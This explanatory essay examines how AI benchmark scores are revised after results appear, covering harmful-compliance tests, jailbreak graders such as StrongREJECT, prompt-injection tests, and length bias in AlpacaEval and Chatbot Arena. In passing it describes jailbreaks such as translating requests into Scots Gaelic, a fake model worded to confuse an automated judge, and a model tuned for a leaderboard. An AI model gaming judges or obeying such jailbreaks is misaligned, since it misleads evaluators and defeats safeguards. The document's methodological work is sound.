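# Revising AI Safety and Capability Benchmarks to Match Expert Intuition

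## What a benchmark measures and what can be changed after the results

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on several models to compare them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter a great deal when EU regulators decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

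Benchmark developers also correct wrong answers, change the scoring or replace tasks. They often do so after seeing the results, sometimes because experts in the field found those results implausible. Such a post hoc revision can correct a faulty measure, but it can also make the benchmark reproduce what the experts already believed, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which has happened.

### A model too weak to do harm

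Suppose evaluators build a test of harmful compliance, meaning how readily an AI agent carries out requests it should refuse. The test has 200 requests, and a model's safety score is the share that do not end in a completed harmful task. A strong model refuses 150 requests and completes the other 50, so it scores 75%. A weak model refuses only 20. It attempts the other 180, fails at 170 because it calls the wrong tools or loses track of the task, and completes 10. It therefore scores 95% and ranks as the safest model.

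Researchers who have used both models object. The evaluators give way and change how they treat failed attempts, for which they have at least two natural options:

| Rule for failed attempts | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe (the original rule) | 75% | 95% |
| Leave them out | 75% | 67% |
| Count them as unsafe | 75% | 10% |

The evaluators picked the new rule to make the ranking agree with the experts, so that agreement can't also serve as a test of the rule. The transcripts are better evidence of whether the change was right. If they show the weak model setting out on 180 harmful tasks, the experts were factually right that incompetence kept the harm low. Whether a safety score should take that into account is a separate question. Someone deciding whether to deploy the weak model next week may only want to know how much damage it would do, which is little,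 while someone checking whether the developer's safety training worked wants to know how often the model tries.

The numbers are invented, but real tests show the same pattern. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an agent called DrugAgent had a harmful success rate of 1.3% but explicitly refused only 8.7% of the time. The paper counted refusals by keyword search, which may have missed some. A closer parallel comes from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks that an agent must carry out with tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on this benchmark. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score, 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3-mini, which answers more than twice as many hard science questions correctly, scored 0.77. The safety score is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the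 model completed, so a failed attempt counts as safe.

### The stages of a score

Getting from the property someone cares about to the claim in an announcement takes several steps, and people can revise each of them.

A benchmark starts with a construct, the property it is meant to measure. The stated aim of *AgentHarm* was to measure both the propensity and the ability of agents to complete harmful tasks, and its score includes capability by design. Under that construct, a failed attempt should receive a lower harm score. A critic who wants to measure propensity alone is asking for a different construct, and checking the arithmetic can't resolve that disagreement.

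Evaluators can also change the items, which are the individual tasks. In the constructed example, they could have kept the scoring and written requests so easy that any model could complete them, so that a willing model would not go undetected because it failed the task.

The scoring rule turns each response into a mark. This is difficult when a response shows both inability and refusal, which can happen, as *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper used a language model to judge whether a conversational reply was a refusal, and separate pattern-matching programs to look for signs of harmful-intent refusal and of incapacity. Nonsensical responses are also hard to score. When Wang and colleagues ran InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in their data, Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only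 116 of the 300 items. It resisted the attack in 31.9% of those 116. Its score over all 300 items is 73.7% if the unusable outputs count as safe and 12.3% if they count as successful attacks.

An aggregation formula then combines the marks into one number, and this formula can be flawed even when every mark is correct. R-Judge, another benchmark in the same audit, has models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe"). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). With π at 52.7%, that comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this program. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance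 on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

The choice of denominator can also change a model's ranking. SABER, a safety test for coding agents by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), excludes runs in which the agent was merely incapable from its headline harm rate, so that a model gains nothing by failing to act. Ling-flash-2.0, which was incapable in 24.6% of runs, ranks seventh safest of 13 models under this rule. Calculating from the published rates, it would rank fourth if those runs were included. Hu and colleagues present the rule as part of the benchmark's design. Evaluators who adopted it only after seeing Ling in fourth place would have a weaker justification for it.

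A threshold determines what decision follows from a score. Suppose the developer in the example has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of the requests. The strong model completes 25%, so it needs them. Raising the threshold to 30% would remove that requirement without changing any score.

The published interpretation is the last stage, the easiest to revise, and perhaps the one evaluators most often forget. The weak model did complete 5% of harmful requests, and the problem was interpreting that result to mean it was the "safest".

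### Validity and reliability

Psychologists had terms for these problems long before language models existed. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. For example, a harmful-compliance score is a valid measure of willingness only if the models with good scores refuse the requests, rather than try and fail to carry them out. *Criterion validity* is agreement with an outcome outside the test that people already care about, as when models that do well on a hacking benchmark also break into more systems in a later live exercise. *Reliability* is consistency. Wang and colleagues split AgentHarm's 44 tasks into random halves and compared the models' scores on each. After a standard correction for test length, the halves correlated at 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A score this consistent could still measure incompetence at the tasks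 rather than unwillingness to do them.

*Face validity* means only that a test looks right. One question in the bias benchmark BBQ describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The question looks like a test of prejudice, but a model that reasons badly will also pick the man some of the time. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Rankings from benchmarks that shared a safety label such as "refusal" often matched weakly or not at all, which may mean that some of the benchmarks are faulty or that the label covers several different properties. Desai and colleagues are careful not to assume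 that the benchmarks are faulty.

An expert's objection to a ranking is hard to place in this scheme. It resembles a judgment of face validity, since the expert is reacting to how a result looks. But when evaluators revise the scoring to satisfy the objection, they make the expert's opinion the criterion, much as developers do openly when they fit automated graders to human ratings.

Most benchmarks provide little evidence for judging whether a revision is sound. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts read 445 benchmark papers from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contentious. Roughly four papers in ten therefore had a definition that most people would accept. Alignment benchmarks often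 had contentious definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Popular accounts of the results do not always match them. Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote in a magazine piece, *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which is true only if a contentious definition counts as an unclear one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety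 benchmarks and also called for more measurement theory. Missing definitions matter for revisions because, without a definition on record, nobody can tell whether a later change made the score a better measure of its construct or replaced the construct.

### Five kinds of revision

| Revision | In the harmful-compliance test | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an error | The grader marked some completed tasks as failures, and the evaluators re-mark them | A fault that anyone can see in the item or the log without knowing which model gains |
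| Redefining the construct | "Safety" used to mean little harm done and now means little willingness to do harm | An argument about what the score is for, preferably with a new name |
| Changing weights or scoring | Failed attempts now count as unsafe | A reason that follows from the construct as already stated |
| Replacing the test | New requests, easy enough for every model | Evidence that the old items could not separate refusal from failure |
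| Moving the threshold | The limit goes from 20% of requests completed to 30% | New evidence about how much harm follows at a given score |

Some people redefine the construct openly. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that scoring agents on whether they refuse or comply combines two separate facts, "emitted no harmful action" and "did the task", into one bit, and that agent safety should instead concern how far an action's scope extends. Readers can see this new definition and dispute it. More often, a redefinition looks like a change in scoring. Comparing the new scoring rule with the definition in place before the results shows whether the rule still measures the same construct.

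In SABER, Hu and colleagues classify a run as "Incapable" when an agent refuses a task it could have done safely, the same label they give to plain failures. This is ordinary scoring for SABER, since its stated aim from the start was that an agent should satisfy the request while leaving files, data and permissions intact. But if an older benchmark that defined safety as doing no harm adopted this rule after an overly cautious model ranked first, it would be redefining safety, even if only a few runs changed category. A model that refused everything would go from perfectly safe to incapable without having harmed anyone, because the benchmark would now measure something like safe competence instead of harmlessness.

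Re-marking unusable outputs, like the 184 from Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent, can be either a repair or a change of scoring. If the log shows a clear answer that the software failed to read because of a stray bracket, re-marking it is a repair. If the model produced nonsense, there is no correct mark, so the evaluator has to choose how to count it, and that is a change of scoring. Wang and colleagues found that weaker models tended to produce more unusable output, so this choice will raise or lower their scores in particular. Methodologists call this freedom to choose among defensible rules analytic flexibility.

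### What "matching intuition" can mean

Experts who say a result looks wrong may be talking about the order of the models, the size of a score, or whether a model is dangerous. Even in the small example above, a result can be wrong in one of these respects and right in another.

Leaving failed attempts out and counting them as unsafe both put the strong model ahead, so a complaint about the order gives no reason to prefer either rule. The weak model scores 67% under the first rule and 10% under the second, and choosing between those scores requires a view about the absolute level, which the experts may not have. They may even agree with the original score about risk, since a model that completes 10 harmful tasks out of 200 is less dangerous today than one that completes 50. The same researcher can consistently believe that the weak model has fewer scruples and that it is safer to release.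 A revision that matches her ranking of the models' scruples then contradicts her judgement of their risk, and announcing that the new scores "match expert judgement" hides that conflict.

### The measure or the experts

When a benchmark score surprises experts, the measure may be wrong, the experts may be wrong, or both. R-Judge can be shown to be flawed without expert judgment, because a program that always gives the same answer outscores real models, and the scoring formula makes this possible. Other cases need some investigation to determine where the error lies.

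It is still unclear why Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm. Its trouble producing usable output on InjecAgent suggests that it may be bad with tools. But Mistral-Nemo does slightly worse on the same science questions and ranked 15th of the 18 models, with a safety score of 0.35, so weakness alone does not produce a high score. Wang and colleagues also had a second grader, Google's Gemini, judge how often the models refused AgentHarm's requests. Those refusal rates agreed with the safety scores at 0.69, so much of the ordering seems to reflect refusal, though this is little evidence about any single model. AgentHarm's scorer records refusals in a separate flag that does not enter the safety score, and Llama-3.1-8B's flags should be checked before anyone changes the rule.

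## When human judgement is a fair standard for a measure

Evaluators may be justified in changing a benchmark because experts dislike its ranking. Schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils helped validate the first intelligence tests, and the sense of touch helped validate the first thermometers. In both cases, people later came to trust the instrument over the judgement that had supported it. A revised benchmark that could never earn that trust would only record what its experts think.

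### Why an expert's objection is evidence

The argument for revision begins with the fact that nobody can observe harmlessness or general capability directly. Evaluators infer them from refusals, completed tasks and exam answers. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the same problem in personality testing. No outcome is accepted by everyone as the true measure of a trait such as proneness to anxiety, and a psychologist who insists on one will keep looking for another standard to check each standard against.

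The second premise is that informed people's judgement carries some information about the construct. This claim is modest, and an example from Cronbach and Meehl shows why it should stay that way. A psychologist tests whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, using a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots and straightening a blotter are both small samples of behaviour, and neither has an obvious claim to be the standard for the other. The same applies to a researcher's judgement after a month with a model and the model's benchmark results on 200 requests.

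If a benchmark score and an expert's judgement both carry information, a disagreement between them is evidence against each. Suppose a theory of paranoia predicts that patients will show certain signs on an inkblot test, and they don't. The test may not measure what its designers say it measures, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. From the failure alone, an investigator can conclude only that the link between test and theory is unreliable. To decide which to give up, the investigator has to look at how well each has done elsewhere. By this reasoning, an expert's objection should count more against a new benchmark than against an established one. Most AI benchmarks are new, and Bean and colleagues found that they often come without any evidence of validity.

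This argument justifies an investigation but not yet a new scoring rule, because the expert may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl add that a rescored test needs validation on fresh data, just as a new test would. They also point out that people can only validate a test together if they mean the same thing by the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it doesn't. Two safety researchers face the same problem if they disagree about whether a clumsy attempt at harm is "unsafe".

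Strictly, they say, researchers validate an inference from a score, so a test used to draw several inferences can be valid for only some of them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts this approach to machine learning. In its version, researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

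### Groups that ought to differ

Some human knowledge about a construct is much firmer than an expert's impression. When the psychologists Thurstone and Chave built a scale of attitudes toward the church, they checked that church members scored differently from people who never went. They weren't trying to measure attendance, but few people would have trusted the scale if the two groups had scored the same.

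AI evaluators can do this more cleanly than psychologists because they can create the groups themselves. A test of harmlessness should distinguish a model from a copy without its safety training. Researchers could use this to find out why Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm. Its weights are public, so they could remove the safety training from a copy and run the benchmark again. If the altered copy still scored near 0.89, incompetence would be producing the score. If the score fell sharply, refusals would explain most of it, and anyone who had found the ranking implausible would have been mistaken. Researchers would also need to check that removing the training had not damaged the model's other abilities.

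Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between test scores and groups thought to differ on the trait being tested. Designers of children's intelligence tests choose items that older children answer better, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect because it would measure little except age. A safety benchmark that exactly reproduced a panel's ranking of models would be suspect for a similar reason.

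### How the thermometer came to overrule the hand

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, gives an instructive example of this kind. Before thermometers, people judged heat by how things felt, and they knew that feeling was unreliable. Elgin's *Iterative Explication*, a philosophical paper that builds on Chang's account, mentions a lake that feels chilly when one dives in and mild a few minutes later. But water froze in cold weather and boiled over a flame no matter who was watching, so the sensations seemed to track something outside the observer.

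The first instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, had no numbers. A liquid or air expanded and contracted, and people accepted that this was related to heat because it broadly agreed with what they felt. Makers then looked for events that always happened at the same degree of heat, settled mainly on the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the scale between those two points into equal steps.

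By then, thermometer readings could conflict with touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for the whole basin. People trusted the thermometer over touch for reasons beyond their original agreement. Cronbach and Meehl, who used the same history half a century before Chang's book, list several. Different observers read the same number, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands.

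Sensation was no help with the next problem. Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at the freezing and boiling points, because their makers set them to, and disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces Chang's comparison:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

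People can't tell by touch whether a bath is at 44 or 50 degrees, and there was no independent way to find the true temperature and check a thermometer against it. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, without having assumed that any of the thermometers was right.

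Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start each stage of knowledge from the previous one, which they know is faulty, and use it to build something that can correct it. "We start from where we stand," he said in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. Elgin adds that a series of revisions needs a criterion for calling one version better than the last. Someone who applies the criterion twice should get the same verdict, and different people should be able to use it and agree on the result. It can start out crude, as long as people can improve it too.

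Closer agreement with experts is a reasonable criterion for a benchmark at first, but a poor one to keep permanently. The same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, so if instrument makers had kept adjusting the thermometer to match touch, it would now give two readings for one basin.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use a similar procedure in logic and ethics. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and their particular inferences to each other. They amend a rule that licenses an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference that breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the method to principles of justice and named the resulting balance reflective equilibrium. He excluded judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to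 gain from the answer.

Reflective equilibrium and the development of the thermometer both start without secure foundations and allow correction in either direction. But reflective equilibrium can end once a person's principles and judgements fit together, while the thermometer also had to account for melting points and gas pressures, which people could not change by adjusting their opinions. A benchmark revision may resemble either one, depending on what the experts objected to. Whether a failed attempt at harm should lower a safety score is partly a question about what people value, and a considered balance of judgements may be the best answer available. But a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack is a question of fact, so a score for it needs more support than agreement with expert opinion.

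Rawls's filter is useful in both cases. It would exclude the judgement of a developer who finds a ranking implausible when its own model has come last.

### The charge of circularity

A critic can object that this reasoning is circular. Evaluators accept the measure because it agrees with the experts, and then cite the measure in support of the experts. Science often starts this way, but that only partly answers the objection, because much pseudoscience does too.

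The history of intelligence testing suggests that a measure first accepted because it agrees with human judgement can later be used to question that judgement. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions, and that they would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists asked what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work, rather than concluding that the test had failed. They may have trusted IQ too much, but they had grounds for using it against teachers' opinions because the scores were also related to other things.

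So the reply to the circularity objection holds only if evaluators could later trust the measure over the judgement that helped to build it. Evaluators who revise a score to satisfy experts should be able to describe in advance a result on which they would trust the score over the experts. If they can't, or if they change the scoring after every new disagreement, the objection stands.

A measure built entirely from people's judgements can be more accurate than those people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgements, and then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), explain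 that human judges are inconsistent and often reach different conclusions from the same case on different days, whereas a formula applies the clinician's policy the same way every time. An automated grader fitted to human ratings may gain accuracy for the same reason, but it will also learn any mistake that the raters make consistently. Goldberg could tell that the formulas were better only because the patients had diagnoses from another source.

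### Which judgements about AI deserve trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein had spent his studying experts who get it right. They expected to disagree when they wrote their paper together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse, and nurses in neonatal wards can spot infections before blood tests detect them. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, and the experts in one fifteen-year study did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

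An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it depends on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak evidence is often consistent. Skill in one task also doesn't carry over to related tasks. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals.

People who work with AI models make many kinds of judgement, and the two conditions sort them roughly as follows:

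| Judgement | Are there stable cues? | How soon does the judge find out? |
|---|---|---|
| This code does what the user asked | Yes | Within minutes, from tests or from the user |
| This answer would help someone commit a crime | Partly: its facts can be looked up | Quickly for the facts, almost never for the crime |
| This new model is more capable than that one | Some, though they shift with each generation | Quickly for the judge's own kind of work |
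| This model would behave badly if nobody were watching | Unclear | Rarely, and good behaviour under observation can mislead |
| This model could help to cause a catastrophe | Unclear | Never, if the safeguards work |

A benchmark designer has good reason to listen when programmers complain that a coding score is wrong, but much less reason when they complain about a score for catastrophic risk.

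Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions often came true because he was spreading the disease. A safety tester could make a milder version of this mistake. If she suspects that a model is dangerous, she'll probe it for longer, find more failures as a result, and take them as confirmation.

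In a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical prediction that Kahneman and Klein cite, the mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8 and the rest were ties. This supports trusting the formula and leaving the score alone where intuition is weak. But such a formula needs many similar past cases and a measurable outcome, and there are hardly any for the last two rows of the table. In those areas, there is little basis for using either expert judgement or the benchmark to correct the other.

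### StrongREJECT and the useless jailbreak

Automated graders, which score models' answers without a human reader, are a test case for these ideas because their designers usually justify them by agreement with people. Some graders assess jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found the reported success rates hard to believe. One paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded in 43% of attempts against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues reran that paper's showcase example, a request for bomb-making instructions, the answers were too vague to be useful.

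They designed a new grader. A language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does an incoherent answer. Like AgentHarm's, this score deliberately combines willingness with ability.

Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to 60 forbidden requests, and took the median rating for each answer. They compared how automated graders and the people ranked 17 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Searching for refusal phrases gave a ranking that correlated at −0.39 with the human one, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people ranked them lower. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated at 0.85. HarmBench, a grader released at about the same time, reached 0.82, which is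 hardly different with only 17 jailbreaks.

However, the human scores were not independent of the grader. Souly and colleagues wrote the guide of more than six pages that instructed raters to imagine themselves as a malicious user and judge how much the answer helped. They had also chosen the features "specific" and "convincing" from a list of ten because these best predicted their own scores on 15 trial requests. The grader and the raters were therefore applying the same people's idea of a successful jailbreak, and a program that looks only for refusals was bound to do badly against it. That idea is sensible, but the grader's agreement with the raters mainly confirms that it applies the idea faithfully.

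A further experiment gave stronger support because it was marked with an answer key and didn't depend on anyone's ratings of harm. Souly and colleagues suspected that older graders overstated success because jailbreaks damage a model's competence. If so, jailbreaks should also hurt performance on harmless questions. They rewrote 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as jailbreak prompts and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower its exam score the most.

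StrongREJECT has since agreed fairly well with labels from people who did not help develop it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same general-purpose language model for the five that need one. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, agreeing with the labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of answers. A newer grader, JADES, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. The first set came from the designers of JADES and the second from the designers of another grader, JailMeter, so Mu points out that either set might have favoured its designers' assumptions. But JADES also came first on the JailMeter set, which makes such bias a less likely explanation for its lead. The percentages on the second set overstate how well every grader performed, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks and a program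 that always answered "failed" would have agreed with 78% of the labels.

Other work from 2026 gives less support for using agreement as a standard. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a small language model used as a grader could agree with a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of answers while under-reporting successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because it classified compliant answers as evasive. When most answers are refusals, a grader can miss nearly all the successful jailbreaks and still agree on most answers. The graders behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, rated 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. The benchmark's documentation advises against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise and relies instead on comparisons with a fixed reference system. It also notes that human labellers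 disagree about such answers, which limits how well any grader can agree with them.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) went further and treated the human labels as fallible. Its automated grader agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 answers, and it had every disagreement relabelled blind, so that people couldn't defer to the grader, and then adjudicated. But this procedure can't correct errors that the grader and the human shared, because only disagreements were reviewed.

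### Long answers in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model and reports how often the model wins, but this automated judge was biased towards long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates what the win rate would have been.

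"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" presented agreement with people as its main evidence for correcting win rates for answer length. The correction raised the correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. In a check that didn't involve the Arena, telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 23% and 64%, but its corrected win rate only between 42% and 52%. This second result is the better argument for the correction, because the Arena's voters turned out to like long answers too.

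The Arena's operators dealt with that in August 2024, when Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" in a post called *Does Style Matter?*. They openly started from rankings that clashed with experience, with GPT-4o mini surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. The Arena already used a form of regression to estimate each model's strength from the votes, and they added terms for the length of an answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, as the doubters had expected.

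This post hoc revision matched expert intuition and is fairly defensible, because the regression estimated the effect of style from everybody's votes and the same correction applied to every model. But the regression can't establish that a taste for length and formatting is a bias. Some answers are longer because they contain more, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. By controlling for style, the operators decided that part of what voters liked should not count, which is close to changing the construct.

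The Arena's history also weakens the earlier argument for AlpacaEval, because AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 was with an Arena ranking that had not yet been corrected for style. If Dubois and colleagues had relied on that correlation alone, the ideal correction would have preserved as strong a preference for long answers as the Arena's voters had.

People then tried to game both measures. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every instruction, worded to confuse the judge, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Checking agreement with human votes on ordinary models had not revealed this weakness. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second in the Arena, while the version Meta released to the public ranked around thirtieth. The Arena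 made the style-controlled ranking its default later that year.

### When graders change their minds

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that the human standard often changes as people apply it. They built a tool that helps developers create automated graders. It proposes criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the graders that best match those marks. In a study with nine practitioners, people kept revising their criteria as they marked. They needed criteria to judge the outputs, but could only work out what their criteria were by judging outputs. The paper calls this criteria drift.

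Drift means that the first fifty human ratings and the last fifty may measure different constructs. It also makes some post hoc revision unavoidable, since a sensible rater will change the rule when she meets a kind of answer she didn't foresee. How serious this is depends on what prompted the change. If a rater realises that a correct recipe with one fatal omission should count as a failure, and she doesn't know which model wrote it, she has learned something about the construct. If she realises this just after seeing that the recipe lowers her favourite model's rank, it is harder to tell what she has learned. Hiding the models' names and re-marking the early answers once the criteria have settled would remove much of the doubt.

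### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some measures have no human ratings in them at all, yet their makers still turn to intuition for reassurance. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

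1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and another benchmark, WeirdML, has a slope of 0.08. If both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

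Epoch AI presented the approach in 2025, with around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It wrote that the method "reassuringly" gave a plausible ranking, with models like GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top. The ranking matched its staff's intuitions "from evaluations and using these models in practice".

Agreement between Epoch's index and the intuitions would be stronger evidence if the intuitions didn't come partly from benchmark scores. People who run benchmarks for a living know which models score well on them, and the index summarises the same kind of scores, so the comparison partly checks benchmark scores against people's memory of them. Experience of using the models is more independent, and for everyday work it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions reasonably well, but nobody can say how much each source contributed to the overall impression.

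The agreement is also easy to get, because almost any sensible way of averaging benchmark scores would have put the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Google near the top in late 2025. A plausible ranking usefully rules out serious mistakes, such as a sign error in the code, but it gives little reason to prefer this formula to a simpler average. It also gives little reason to believe that one number can describe a model's capability, an assumption that Epoch itself calls over-simplified.

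Epoch could run harder tests of the index. Its data for that presentation ended on 17 November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus came out. Before fitting the index to those models' scores, Epoch could have asked staff who had used them to write down where they expected each model to rank. It could also remove a benchmark, estimate each model's capability from the remaining benchmarks, and see whether the formula predicts the missing scores better than the experts do. If the formula did better, that would be a reason to believe the index the next time its ranking looks wrong.

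## How choosing a measure by its result misleads

The evaluators in the harmful-compliance example had three defensible ways to treat a failed attempt, and their choice could change the weak model's score from 95% to 10%. In 2011, three psychologists showed how much false evidence this kind of freedom can produce, even if researchers report nothing untrue.

### How false positives build up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) described an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if the song had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant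 if the p-value is below 0.05.

The song hadn't changed anyone's age. The paper later explains that 34 students took part and each heard one of three songs, one of which the researchers left out of the report. The researchers checked the results after every ten or so participants and hadn't decided in advance when to stop. They also asked each student a dozen questions, from politics to the square root of 100, and used one answer, the father's age, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

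Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments at a time to measure how much each freedom contributes. The basic design had two groups of 20, with all the data drawn at random from the same normal distribution, so there was no real difference to find. They analysed each experiment in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives |
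|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

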